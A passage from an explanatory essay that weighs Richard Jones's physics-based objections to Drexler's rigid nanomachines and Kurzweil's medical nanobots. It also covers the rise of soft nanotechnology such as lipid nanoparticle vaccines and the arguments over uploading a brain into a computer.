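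Jones wrote that even diamond might not be stiff enough. The last two rows of the table, which come from the standard formula for a bending beam, show that this depends on the part's shape. Bending stiffness grows with the fourth power of thickness, so a rod one-tenth as thick as the lever wobbles a hundred times as far. Stretching matters less, and Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the lengthwise displacement of the same thick lever at only about 0.001 nanometres. Designers can therefore reduce noise by making parts short and thick, though this means placing more atoms. Displacement varies with the square root of absolute temperature, so cooling with liquid nitrogen only halves it.

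Drexler applied this physics to a robot arm that would position molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe the arm as 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with about four million atoms in 49 parts. Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* treats thermal noise correctly and that the tip of such an arm could stay within an atom's width of its target. But he pointed out that the book applied the theory to no other engineering design, and that an accurate tip might not be enough for a whole machine to work. Each part of a mechanism adds its own motion to that of the part holding it. If ten parts in a row each wander independently by 0.02 nanometres, the last one wanders by about 0.06.

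He also objected to how the moving parts were mounted. Nanorex, a company that wrote software for designing nanomachines, had published simulations of gears and bearings that wobbled visibly even though the software held some of their atoms in fixed positions. In a real machine the supports would wobble too. Jones asked for room-temperature simulations of fairly complex machines in which both the mechanism and its mounting could move. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle had used the same square-root formula to work out how stiff an assembler's outer shell must be to serve as a base for its positioning arm. Their estimate was a useful start, but it treated the shell as a simple plate and did not show a machine running.

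In their 2008 letter they made a different point, that diamond motors, unlike the motors in living cells, do not need thermal noise to run. Jones agreed, but replied that noise would probably be very harmful to such motors and that nothing in the body can escape it. His argument was stronger, because a motor that does not need noise may still be unable to tolerate it.

Hogg and colleagues came closer to the test that Jones wanted. They simulated a small diamond rotor inside a diamond housing, with 10,345 atoms in all, at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. A short chain of carbon atoms at each end bonded the rotor to the housing and served as its axle. In each of five simulations, the rotor turned about 80 times in five nanoseconds. It kept its shape so well that its moment of inertia, which depends on how far its atoms lie from the axis, varied by less than 1 percent. It behaved almost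 exactly like a rigid wheel with a slight random jitter.

The housing still had 514 fixed atoms, about 5 percent of the total, but the rest could vibrate freely. This answers much of Jones's complaint for a single rotor, but not for a train of gears, where the tolerances add up. The simulation also assumed that no bond would break, so it cannot show whether the part is chemically stable. To assess stability, Hogg and colleagues relied on quantum calculations for similar hydrogen-coated diamonds and on experiments with similar molecules, because nobody can yet make the rotor.

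### Friction and lost energy

When an object shrinks to a tenth of its width, its surface area falls a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold. Forces between surfaces therefore matter more in smaller machines. Many microscopic silicon devices already fail because their parts rub together or stick permanently.

Drexler's supporters expected to avoid this with atomically perfect surfaces and a vacuum free of stray molecules. Jones agreed that clean diamond should have very low friction by everyday standards, especially where the atoms of the two surfaces do not line up. But he wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with molecular simulations, such as those by Harrison and colleagues in 1992.

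He also questioned whether "friction" is a useful idea for objects this small. Energy leaks from the motion a designer wants into random vibrations of the atoms, which are heat. This happens because real bonds stop behaving as perfect springs when they stretch too far, which lets energy pass from one motion to another. Jones thought one of the Nanorex simulations showed this leak quite clearly. Because Drexler's machines would pack large moving surfaces into small volumes and run at high power, even a small leak could heat them enough to rearrange their surfaces. He asked Drexler's supporters to apply the new research on nanoscale friction to their designs, and to simulate simple mechanisms under power.

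Freitas and Merkle replied in 2008 by citing superlubricity, the near disappearance of friction between certain surfaces. Two egg trays with the same spacing lock together when stacked. If the spacings differ, the bumps of one tray cannot all settle into the hollows of the other, and the sideways forces largely cancel. Two rigid crystals whose atoms do not line up behave similarly. Experimenters had already measured this effect.

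Jones accepted that superlubricity was real, and had allowed for it in 2005 when he mentioned surfaces that do not line up. He objected that it requires rigid surfaces. Diamond is rigid in large blocks, but machine parts a few nanometres across would be "rather floppy" at room temperature. He wanted to see simulations of friction in properly designed machinery.

Hogg and colleagues supplied one eight years later. A good bearing slows so gradually that simulating the entire slowdown takes too much computing, so they measured friction indirectly. Contact with surrounding atoms both slows a rotor and gives it the random kicks that make it jitter, so physicists can calculate the drag from the jitter. They use a rule called the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, here σ² = 2kTJγ, where σ is the strength of the kicks, J is the rotor's moment of inertia and γ is the rate at which it slows.

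They first tried the method on one carbon nanotube spinning inside another. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, and laboratories have built sliding bearings from nested pairs. The inner tube lost most of its speed in about 2.4 nanoseconds, or some twenty turns, and the jitter method agreed with direct measurement of the slowdown. The diamond rotor would take about 70 nanoseconds (plus or minus 40), or roughly 1,100 turns. At the same speed, it would lose about 1/120 as much energy as the nanotubes.

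The simulation's result favors Drexler's side, but the simulated bearing avoids the problem Jones raised. Its rotor turns on single chemical bonds and has no sliding surfaces, whereas many of the bearings in *Nanosystems* slide, although Drexler included bonded axles too. Hogg and colleagues also chose a very symmetrical shape that they expected to have little friction. Laboratory evidence is encouraging but indirect. They point to nested nanotubes and flakes of graphene (single sheets of carbon) that slide back into place by themselves in air after being pulled apart. But an experiment that forced a crowded chemical bond to rotate needed about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, over 3,000 times what the simulated rotor loses in a turn. A well-designed machine might recover much of that energy.

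Jones's worry about heat still applies even though the simulated rotor has very low friction. At the simulated speed of 16 billion turns a second, each rotor would give off about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts. A rotor and its housing occupy only about 200 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre packed with them would produce about 1,200 watts, as much as an electric heater. The heat falls with the square of the speed, so at a thousandth of the speed the same cubic millimetre would give off about a milliwatt. Designers could therefore avoid overheating by running the machines slowly or spacing them out, but they would lose some of the enormous output per volume that made the machines attractive.

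The futurist Michael Vassar made a similar argument in a comment that a reader passed on to Soft Machines. He expected noise and friction to force some redesign, and perhaps to slow the machines by a factor of two or three, but not to stop them. The rotor simulation supports his view for single bearings.

### The unfinished motor

Jones traced the confidence of Drexler's supporters that his machines could be powered to one design in *Nanosystems*, an electrostatic motor. A Van de Graaff generator builds up a high voltage by carrying electric charge to a metal dome on a moving belt. The motor resembles this generator in reverse. A voltage puts charge on the rim of a wheel, electric forces pull the charged rim round, and the charge leaves on the other side.

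Jones called the idea very ingenious, but found more difficulties the further he thought it through. Drexler discussed the motor's power, efficiency, start-up and speed control, but Jones complained that his account was only a broad outline and had not specified the materials. The rim picks up its charge by making electrical contact with materials that hold their electrons more or less tightly. Some of these materials would probably be metals, and small pieces of metal are likely to have unstable surfaces, the problem Jones raised in his first challenge.

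Thermal noise also affects the contacts. If the metal parts touched, they would stick, so in Drexler's design electrons cross a small gap by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them pass through a barrier they don't have the energy to get over. The current typically drops tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre added to the gap. If thermal noise moves the rim by 0.02 nanometres, the current changes by a factor of about 1.6, which a motor could probably tolerate, but a movement of 0.2 nanometres changes it a hundredfold. Jones asked for a design that specified every atom, followed by a test.

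Nobody seems to have built Drexler's motor. Researchers have built electrostatic motors from nanotubes. *Carbon Nanotube Electron Windmills* (Bailey, 2008) describes them as having a metal plate on the outer tube, which electrodes outside the motor pull round. Bailey proposed replacing the plate and electrodes with a current of electrons that would twist the tube as it passed through, and calculated that this could overcome friction. The motors already built show that electricity can turn a very small shaft, but they work differently from Drexler's.

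Theorists have come closer to his principle. *Dynamics of a nano-scale rotor driven by single-electron tunneling* (2012) analyses a rod that picks up and releases single electrons at its ends, so that a steady voltage can keep it turning. *Rotational directionality via symmetry-breaking in an electrostatic motor* (2016) examines how to make a similar motor turn in a chosen direction. The 2012 model describes the device with three numbers, for tunnelling distance, field strength and damping. It supports the physics of Drexler's idea, but does not specify which atoms to use or show whether they would stay where a designer put them.

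The lack of a motor may be less of an obstacle than Jones suggested. Vassar argued that molecular manufacturing does not need one, because diamond or nanotube pistons could transmit force from larger machinery outside. That might well work for a benchtop factory, but a nanobot in the bloodstream would have to carry its own motor or find some other source of power.

### Jones's verdict since 2005

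IEEE Spectrum introduced Jones's 2008 article on its contents page with the claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", but Jones had not written that. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that he had said in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law. In his 2009 reply to Freitas and Merkle, Jones conceded that "none of my objections amounts to a proof of physical impossibility".

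Jones claimed in the 2008 article that rigid machines might work only in a narrow range of conditions. If they needed low temperatures and a vacuum, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That goes too far, because chip factories already carry out many steps in a vacuum and sell the products to people who use them in air. But his judgement is fair for nanobots, which have to work in warm blood.

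Jones thought a long period without results should itself lower expectations. Under the 2005 post, he recalled a debate in Nottingham at which Drexler's supporters kept insisting that one problem or another would not be a "showstopper". The physicist Laurence Eaves answered that he saw no "show-starters".

In an interview that the Foresight Institute discussed in about 2014, Jones said there had been some progress on surfaces, noise and friction after Nanorex released its software, but he thought it had stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor. James Lewis, who wrote the institute's commentary and was sympathetic to Drexler, agreed that the issues remained largely unanswered.

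Jones recently wrote in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his Soft Machines review of Becker's book, that there has been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology, though he still warns against calling it impossible.

"Close to zero" is a fair description of the hardware, since the Ottawa company's short carbon chains are still a long way from the diamond gears, bearings and motors in *Nanosystems*. It is too harsh on the theory, since Hogg and colleagues' rotor passed a good part of the tests Jones set for noise and friction. But few people have run those tests. When Jones searched the literature in 2006, he went through more than 500 papers on DNA nanotechnology, compared with what he called a "handful" on Drexler's approach. The slow progress is therefore good evidence against Kurzweil's date of 2025, but much weaker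 evidence that the machines would fail if built.

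## Nanobots in the body and the softer alternative

Kurzweil's medical nanobots would have to work in blood, which is warm, wet and crowded with sticky molecules. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, argued that Kurzweil and his allies had chosen the wrong engineering for this environment. They pictured cogs, gears and motors small enough to fit inside a cell, whereas Jones thought successful devices would look more like the molecules cells already contain. He doubted that the laboratory work of the time would bring about the transformation Kurzweil hoped for: "Not in the next century, anyway."

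Kurzweil based his nanobot forecast partly on extrapolation. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he started with a pea-sized device, predicted that technology would become a hundred thousand times smaller in 25 years, and concluded that millions of robots the size of blood cells would then keep people healthy from inside. If he meant smaller in volume, the device would be only about 46 times narrower, or 0.15 millimetres across. That is too wide to fit in a capillary, which is no more than about 0.01 millimetres wide. Jones's more basic objection was that a machine designed for one size may not work at another.

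### Swimming and steering

The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia, its tendency to keep going, with the drag from the fluid's viscosity. For an object of length L moving at speed v,

Re = ρvL/η,

where ρ is the fluid's density and η its viscosity. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. A robot one micrometre long (a thousandth of a millimetre) that moves at 100 micrometres a second therefore has a Reynolds number of

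1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.0001.

A human swimmer's Reynolds number is about two million. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, Jones wrote that water in a cell behaves like thick molasses. That comparison is too mild for this robot. To swim at the robot's Reynolds number, a person would need a fluid some twenty billion times as viscous as water, and molasses is only several thousand times as viscous.

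At such a low Reynolds number, inertia hardly matters. If the robot's motor stopped, drag would halt it in well under a microsecond, within a small fraction of the width of an atom. The physicist Edward Purcell explained in 1977 that a swimmer in these conditions gets nowhere by repeating a motion that looks the same forwards and backwards, such as a scallop opening and closing its shell. Each stroke undoes the one before, however fast the swimmer makes it. Viscosity therefore rules out many familiar designs, but bacteria can still swim by turning corkscrew-shaped tails.

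Steering is harder because water molecules hit the robot from all sides and turn it at random, an effect called Brownian motion. A sphere of radius R loses its heading after a typical time of 8πηR³/kT. This time is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a robot one-tenth as wide loses its heading a thousand times sooner.

| Width of a robot moving at 100 µm/s | Reynolds number | Keeps its heading for | Distance covered in that time |
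|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 0.001 | 13 minutes | 8 cm |
| 1 µm | 0.0001 | 0.8 seconds | 80 µm |
| 0.1 µm | 0.00001 | 0.0008 seconds | 0.08 µm |

Jones helped to measure this effect in *Self-motile colloidal particles* (Howse, Jones and colleagues, 2007). The team coated one side of plastic spheres 1.62 micrometres wide with platinum and put them in hydrogen peroxide solution. The platinum breaks the peroxide down into water and oxygen, and the extra molecules on that side drive the sphere along. One sphere in a 10 percent solution moved at 3.1 micrometres a second and kept its direction for about 3.9 seconds before it wandered. At the highest peroxide concentration, the spheres still spread out nearly thirty times as fast as they would have by Brownian motion alone. At those rates, a sphere that held its course would travel a millimetre in about five and a half minutes, but a wandering one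 would typically take nearly eight hours to get that far.

A nanobot could do better if it had sensors. Bacteria find food by swimming in short runs and tumbling to change direction, and they tumble less often when conditions improve. A nanobot that only had to circulate would not need to swim, because the blood would carry it. But a nanobot would struggle to swim upstream, since blood moves through capillaries at several hundred micrometres a second. To stay beside a chosen cell, it would have to hold on to the vessel wall.

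### Proteins and sticky surfaces

Objects this small stick to surfaces easily and are hard to detach. Nearby molecules attract each other through the van der Waals force, which comes from small fluctuations in their electric charge. For a smooth one-micrometre sphere touching a flat surface in water, a standard formula gives an attraction of roughly ten nanonewtons. That is about ten thousand times the force the sphere needs to swim at 100 micrometres a second. Jones wrote in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that a tiny submarine in a blood vessel would probably stick to the first surface it met.

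Drexler complained to Jones about that article, partly because it used an artist's picture of a submarine that Drexler was not responsible for, and Jones had some sympathy. Sticking can also be avoided, as it is in real blood, where soft, water-filled layers of sugar chains cover both the cells and the vessel walls and keep them apart.

Proteins make the problem worse because they stick to most surfaces. Albumin, the most common protein in blood plasma, would hit a one-micrometre robot more than a hundred million times a second. If every molecule stuck, albumin would cover the robot in about a millisecond. Jones expected such a layer to clog the robot's valves and filters and to provoke the body's defences.

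Freitas and Merkle replied that engineers can already control how strongly proteins stick to nanoparticles. The usual method is to cover the surface with a dense brush of polyethylene glycol (PEG), a flexible polymer that holds water. Jones answered on Soft Machines that these brushes work well in laboratory glassware but much less well in the body, which still clears "stealth" liposomes (hollow, PEG-coated fatty particles) fairly quickly. Half of each dose of Doxil, a cancer drug carried in such particles, leaves the blood in two or three days. That is long enough for a drug, but Kurzweil wanted robots that would patrol the blood for years.

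Freitas and Merkle also called diamond particles chemically inert and biocompatible. Jones agreed that they were inert, but thought his opponents had misunderstood biocompatibility. Surgeons use stents coated with diamond-like carbon, and blood tends not to clot on them, because albumin sticks to the coating in preference to fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting. A stent can work under a layer of albumin, but a robot that has to pump and sense molecules through its surface may not be able to.

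Freitas and Merkle then said they understood that nanorobots would need coatings, and Freitas had already considered PEG and even mechanical scrapers for one of his designs. A reader of Soft Machines proposed a soft coating over a hard core, with a controlled space between them. This looks like the best answer to Jones's objection about proteins, but it means accepting much of his argument, because the part of the robot that touched the body would be soft nanotechnology.

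### The feed-through problem

Freitas and Merkle expected to protect a nanorobot's gears by sealing them inside a housing. Jones replied that the housing would need openings. A medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules with the blood, whereas a computer chip can work in a dusty office because only electrical signals pass in and out of it.

Jones's fifth Soft Machines challenge was how Drexler's machines could let in the molecules they need while keeping out water and oxygen, which are small, common and reactive. The machines need what Drexler called a eutactic environment, in which every molecule is controlled, because a stray molecule could react with an exposed part and permanently damage it. *Nanosystems* includes a "molecular mill" to do this, but Jones considered it a rough sketch. Drexler's supporters pointed to the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that such a device can exist.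 Jones replied that those pumps work only because they are flexible, and that they make mistakes. A cell's calcium pump distinguishes calcium from sodium well enough for the cell, which can tolerate some errors.

Freitas had worked out a more detailed answer than a reader of Jones's criticism would expect. His best-known nanobot is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell about a micrometre across. According to the Foresight Institute, it would contain 18 billion structural atoms, a billion times as many as the Ottawa researchers placed in their letter X. It would run on glucose from the blood and receive a doctor's instructions as sound waves. Twelve pumping stations around its middle would move oxygen, carbon dioxide and water in and out.

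Each station would use sorting rotors, which Freitas describes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. A rotor is a disc with twelve pockets around its rim, and the disc and its housing together contain roughly 100,000 atoms. Each pocket fits one kind of molecule and picks one up when it faces the blood. The disc then turns until the pocket faces the inside of the robot, and a rod pushes the molecule out. At 86,000 turns a second, one rotor would move about a million molecules a second.

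No pocket is perfectly selective, so Freitas puts several rotors in a row. He assumes that each stage improves the ratio of wanted to unwanted molecules by a factor of 10,000. If only one molecule in a billion is wanted at the start, the ratio after five stages is 10⁻⁹ × (10⁴)⁵ = 10¹¹, or a hundred billion wanted molecules for each unwanted one. Freitas argues that one unwanted molecule in ten billion is good enough, because a cubic micrometre holds only about ten billion small molecules.

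That standard covers only the molecules inside the robot at one moment, not those that pass through later. At a million molecules a second, an error rate of one in ten billion would let in an unwanted molecule roughly every three hours, or about a hundred over the million seconds that Freitas gives as a rotor's minimum lifetime. The respirocyte may be safe from this objection because a tank of oxygen could easily tolerate them, but a machine with the exposed reactive tools that mechanosynthesis requires probably could not.

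Jones's own test was too strict. He asked for a rigid valve or pump that excluded water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency", and later told a reader that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. The minimum energy needed to concentrate a molecule by a factor r is kT × ln r, which becomes infinite for perfect purity. But the minimum for near-perfect purity is low, because it grows only with the logarithm of r. Raising r from ten thousand to ten billion multiplies the minimum energy by only 2.5.

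Energy is therefore no obstacle to a very good pump, but nobody has designed one atom by atom. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* is the Nanofactory Collaboration's list of open problems. Freitas and Merkle last changed it in September 2024, and it still includes a detailed design for a pump that excludes oxygen and water with "nearly 100% efficiency".

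### How soft nanotechnology works

Jones's alternative is soft nanotechnology, in which designers build with flexible molecules and use the thermal motion that would disturb a rigid machine. Jones (2009) explains in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* that the forces between the parts of soft materials have about the same energy as thermal motion. A small change in acidity, temperature or chemistry can therefore make the material rearrange itself.

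Cells build much of their machinery by self-assembly. A lipid molecule, for example, has a head that attracts water and an oily tail that repels it. In water, random motion brings lipids together, and they form a double layer with the tails hidden inside. The layer can close into a hollow sphere, called a vesicle or liposome. Nobody has to position the molecules, because their chemistry determines the structure. Weak bonds also let a misplaced molecule come loose and reattach, so self-assembly can correct some of its own errors. But lipids do not determine the size of a vesicle, and a single batch often contains a wide range of sizes.

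Cells also use changes of shape where an engineer might use a lever or a switch. When the right signal arrives, a channel protein in the cell membrane changes shape and lets potassium through. Jones describes a simple artificial version, a surface covered with chains of a weak acid. The chains collapse against the surface in acidic water, but when the water becomes less acidic they pick up electric charge, repel one another and stretch out.

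Cells can move molecules over short distances by diffusion, in which random motion spreads them without any motor. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance, so a small protein in water diffuses one micrometre in about two milliseconds but needs about two days to go a centimetre. People need a heart because diffusion, which works well inside a bacterium, is too slow to carry molecules around a human body.

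Drexler argued that engineers should be able to outdo biology, because evolution had only soft materials and no foresight. Jones replied that billions of years of evolution had adapted those materials very well to warm water. Drexler objected that machines that work without water had never evolved, so nobody could know how good they might be. Jones accepted that the best design depends on the environment, and he did not rule out hard machines in a vacuum near absolute zero. He thought machines that work at room temperature were more interesting, especially for medicine.

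His argument is persuasive for a device that is wet throughout, but less so for the respirocyte, which would be dry inside and wet only on its surface. Neither evolution nor engineering has explored that combination.

### Motors, DNA and vaccines

Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecular machines. Feringa's motor, first reported in 1999, is a single molecule with two halves joined by a double bond. Light twists one half into a strained position. Thermal motion then lets it relax, and the molecule's shape makes it turn forwards as it does so. Two rounds of light and heat complete a full turn. The motor depends on thermal noise, as Jones would have predicted.

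In 2011 Feringa's group used four such motors as the wheels of a "car" a few nanometres long, which moved across copper when electrons from a scanning tunnelling microscope hit it. In 2018 the group made threads that were 95 percent water and bent like muscles under light. These are advances in chemistry, but they are far from medical use, because light does not reach far into the body and the motors still have to be connected to something useful.

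DNA has proved easier to design with. Its four chemical letters pair in a fixed way, so a chemist can choose sequences that will assemble into a planned shape. The American chemist Ned Seeman began developing this idea in the 1980s. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at Caltech used about 200 short strands to fold one long strand into flat shapes about 100 nanometres wide, including a smiling face. He mixed the strands in salt water, heated them and let them cool, and billions of copies formed at once. On Soft Machines, Jones calls DNA nanotechnology a version of digital control over molecular structures, within a narrow range of materials. It comes closer than anything else to Drexler's promise of turning files into objects, but it cannot make steel beams or silicon chips.

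Lipid nanoparticles have had by far the largest effect on people's lives. The BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines use them to deliver messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for a viral protein. RNA on its own breaks down quickly and cannot easily get into cells. Manufacturers mix it rapidly with four kinds of lipid, and the mixture assembles itself into particles about 100 nanometres wide. One of the lipids is positively charged only in acid. It binds the RNA during manufacture, which takes place in acid, and is nearly neutral in the body. When a cell takes the particle into an acidic compartment, the lipid becomes charged again and helps break the compartment open, releasing the RNA. In the main trial of the BioNTech vaccine, which involved about 43,000 people, 8 vaccine recipients fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 placebo recipients, an efficacy of 95 percent.

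These particles use self-assembly and a chemical switch, and some work better because proteins stick to them. In 2018 American regulators approved patisiran, a drug for a rare nerve disease that also uses lipid nanoparticles. In the blood, the particles pick up a protein called apolipoprotein E, which liver cells recognise and take in along with the particles. Freitas and Merkle treated protein adsorption as something to prevent, but here it helps deliver the drug.

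All this supports Jones's view of which kind of engineering suits the body, but a lipid nanoparticle performs only one task, once. It has no motor and cannot navigate, and much of its cargo never escapes from the compartment in which the cell takes it up. It also came more from decades of work on lipids and drug delivery than from nanotechnology as a new field. Jones had complained in Physics World that people were crediting nanotechnology with the achievements of older sciences.

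### Devices called nanorobots

Some recent devices come closer to the popular idea of a nanobot. In 2018 Suping Li, Hao Yan and colleagues reported a cancer treatment made from a sheet of DNA, 90 by 60 nanometres, rolled into a tube. The tube carried thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The fastenings along its edge opened when they touched a protein found on the blood vessels of tumours, and the exposed thrombin cut off the tumour's blood supply. The researchers injected the tubes into the veins of mice, and in one cancer model median survival rose from 20.5 to 45 days.

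In 2024 Cristina Simó, Samuel Sánchez and colleagues tested silica particles that swim in urine. The particles carry urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea, and this reaction propels them much as peroxide propelled Jones's spheres, but without the toxic fuel. The researchers loaded the particles with radioactive iodine and put them into the bladders of mice with bladder cancer. The treatment shrank the tumours by about 90 percent. Swimming probably helped by mixing the particles through the urine, but the particles did not steer towards the tumours.

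In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich kept the power source and steering outside the body, using magnetic fields to guide a soft, dissolving capsule containing iron oxide particles. The capsule delivered its drug to the right place in more than 95 percent of tests. The team also steered it through blood vessels in pigs and the fluid around a sheep's brain. The capsule is the most robot-like of the three devices, but far too wide to enter a capillary.

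Most targeted particles do worse than these. In 2016 Stefan Wilhelm, Warren Chan and colleagues reviewed ten years of experiments on nanoparticles injected into animals with tumours, and found that a median of 0.7 percent of the dose reached the tumour. Some of the particles were soft, so following biology's methods is not enough to get a drug to its target.

In his 2009 reply to Freitas and Merkle, Jones expected drug carriers that would target diseased cells, respond to their surroundings and perform simple logical operations with molecules. He thought about twenty years was a reasonable time to expect better treatments for serious diseases. The DNA tube closely fits his description, though it was tested in mice. The vaccines fit it only in part, since they respond to acidity but do little targeting, and their greatest success was in preventing an infection. Jones also warned in his 2009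 paper that sensing and information processing had only just begun and that artificial systems were nowhere near copying themselves as cells do, and in both respects they are still far behind biology.

He has therefore been right so far about which materials would reach patients first. Hard nanobots have had little chance to compete. Freitas and Merkle estimated that their field had received no more than about $150,000 a year, compared with about a billion dollars a year for the American nanotechnology programme. More money might have produced the missing pump design, but someone would still have had to build the pump. Kurzweil's original deadline for nanobots that reverse ageing is three years away, and there is still no respirocyte to test, even in a mouse.

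## Copying a brain into a computer

In Kurzweil's plan for mind uploading, nanobots in the brain's capillaries would first record the neurons around them and send out the data by radio. A powerful enough computer would then run a copy of the brain. The cells lining these capillaries form a barrier that keeps most substances out of the brain, so he suggested that a nanobot could stay in the blood and push an arm less than 20 nanometres wide through the barrier. The arm would need to reach only about 50 micrometres, because almost every neuron lies within two or three cells of a capillary.

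Kurzweil estimated that a copy of a particular person would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 10¹⁸ bits of memory. That is a thousand times the speed he thought sufficient for human-level intelligence. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so his figures allow 100,000 calculations per second and 10,000 bits for each connection. In 2005 he expected a thousand dollars to buy this much computing in the early 2030s, and uploading to follow by the end of that decade. In an article adapted from a July 2006 lecture, he postponed uploading to the 2040s (Kurzweil, 2007), long before his 2024 sequel.

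In the same lecture he agreed that nobody could copy a person atom by atom, so scientists would first have to learn which features of a brain matter. He expected them to learn this by reverse engineering the brain on the way to human-level AI. AI has since advanced largely without that work, so its progress is little help in predicting when scientists will learn this.

### Two citations that did not hold up

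Kurzweil thought the most important kind of uploading would be gradual, with implants and nanobots taking over more and more of a person's thinking until the biological part hardly mattered. This requires devices that exchange signals with neurons, and he claimed in his 2005 book that they already existed. He wrote that "neuron transistors" could detect or trigger a neuron's firing without touching it, and that quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, could also link neurons to electronics non-invasively.

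In February 2009 Jones looked up the papers that Kurzweil cited and described them on Soft Machines. Peter Fromherz's group at the Max Planck Institute had indeed passed signals both ways between neurons and transistors. But the neurons had to touch the transistors, and the researchers had grown the neurons in a flat layer on the chip. Nobody had done it in a living brain, and Jones found it hard to see how anyone could. The quantum-dot paper reported only a way to attach the dots to the surface of neurons. It suggested that future devices "could" control neurons, but Jones found no progress towards this in later papers that cited it.

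Jones said he chose his example fairly randomly, and two citations cannot show how reliable a whole book is. But both mistakes made the technology that the gradual route depends on look closer than it was. Implants that record single neurons still work by contact. Max Schons, a physician who led a large review of brain emulation in 2025, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that these implants usually record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time and that their electrodes damage the tissue they enter.

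### Jones's case against uploading

Jones set out his main argument in *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014). A simulation would pass his practical test if it accurately predicted a person's behaviour and convinced an observer that it had captured that person's identity. He accepted that the brain is a kind of computer and saw no need for new physics to explain it.

Jones started with the brain's wiring. Neurons send electrical signals along thin fibres and pass them on at junctions called synapses, of which a human brain has at least a hundred trillion. The thinnest fibres are a few hundred nanometres wide. Scanners that work on living people show details only down to about a millimetre, so to trace the fibres researchers have to slice the brain and put the slices under an electron microscope. Jones expected somebody to map a whole human brain this way within decades, though the method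 would work only on a dead one.

Such a map would not be enough to run a simulation. Researchers have good equations for how a signal travels along a fibre and crosses a synapse, but the equations contain quantities, such as synaptic strength, that vary between synapses and change as the brain works. Researchers cannot work out these quantities from the wiring or measure them all in a living brain.

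Jones then explained why engineers can easily simulate the processor in a phone, though a sceptic might object that no two processors have the same atoms. Engineers design transistors with sharp thresholds, so that small physical differences don't turn a 0 into a 1, and a simulation can then ignore the atoms and reproduce only the logic. No evolutionary pressure separated the brain's logic from its physics in this way. Processing information also changes the brain's connections, so there is no fixed hardware to copy.

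Neurons and synapses depend on proteins that change shape. Some open a channel when the voltage across a cell's membrane changes, and others respond when a chemical binds to them. Chains of such changes strengthen or weaken synapses, which is how the brain stores memories. The biologist Dennis Bray pointed out in 1995 that a single protein can act as a logic gate, switching on only when the right molecules are present. An amoeba has no neurons and uses networks of such proteins to find food.

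Jones concluded that the molecule is the basic unit of the brain's computation, and that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable computer could do. A synapse contains hundreds of thousands of protein molecules, so Kurzweil's 10,000 bits per connection would be too few even to list them.

In a later Soft Machines review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds, Jones argued that a perfect snapshot of a brain would not be enough for an upload to keep learning. The upload would also need an accurate model of how molecules and connections change with experience, which he considered an even larger task.

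Jones was certain that nobody now alive would be uploaded, but much less sure that uploading was impossible in principle. His only argument that it was impossible was a speculation that the random motion of the brain's molecules comes from quantum fluctuations that no computer could reproduce. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a computer can add random noise to a simulation, as Jones himself explained, and a copy need only vary in the way the original would have varied.

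### How much detail is enough?

Jones reprinted the essay in *Against Transhumanism*, a short e-book. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco replied in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016) that the brain obeys physical laws, so engineers who understood those laws could reproduce the features that matter. If silicon lacked some necessary property, they would have to build a material that had it. Prisco agreed with Jones about timing, and thought uploading very unlikely for anyone alive at the time and more plausible for "our grandchildren, or theirs".

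Hanson objected to the claim about evolution in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, writing that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though nobody designed them. The fruit fly, for example, has a physical ring of neurons that works as a compass. As the fly turns, the spot of active neurons moves around the ring.

Brain-emulation researchers also expect that a coarser model may be enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed this as "scale separation" in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). For example, a few simple laws predict a gas's pressure and temperature, even though nobody can follow its trillions of molecules. Kurzweil similarly pointed out that the pancreas's control of insulin is easier to model than the full chemistry of one of its cells.

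Jones showed that evolution need not have produced a level at which molecules can be ignored, but he did not show that no such level exists. The randomness he emphasized counts against his argument, because water molecules constantly knock the brain's proteins about and people still keep their memories and personalities. Many molecular details must therefore not matter. Jones also argued that a dead brain lacks the electrical state of a living one. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories, so memory must survive in the brain's structure and chemistry.

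Nobody knows which parts of that chemistry a copy would need. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who supports emulation, complained in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the roadmap was mostly about scanning the brain's structure and did not explain how to work out what an unfamiliar component does from its inputs and outputs. He thought the right level of detail depended on that.

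### Maps without nanobots

Researchers have made good progress on wiring diagrams, or connectomes, without nanobots. They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compared these maps with the best recordings of living brains. The fly's row also includes a newer map, with neuron counts from Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

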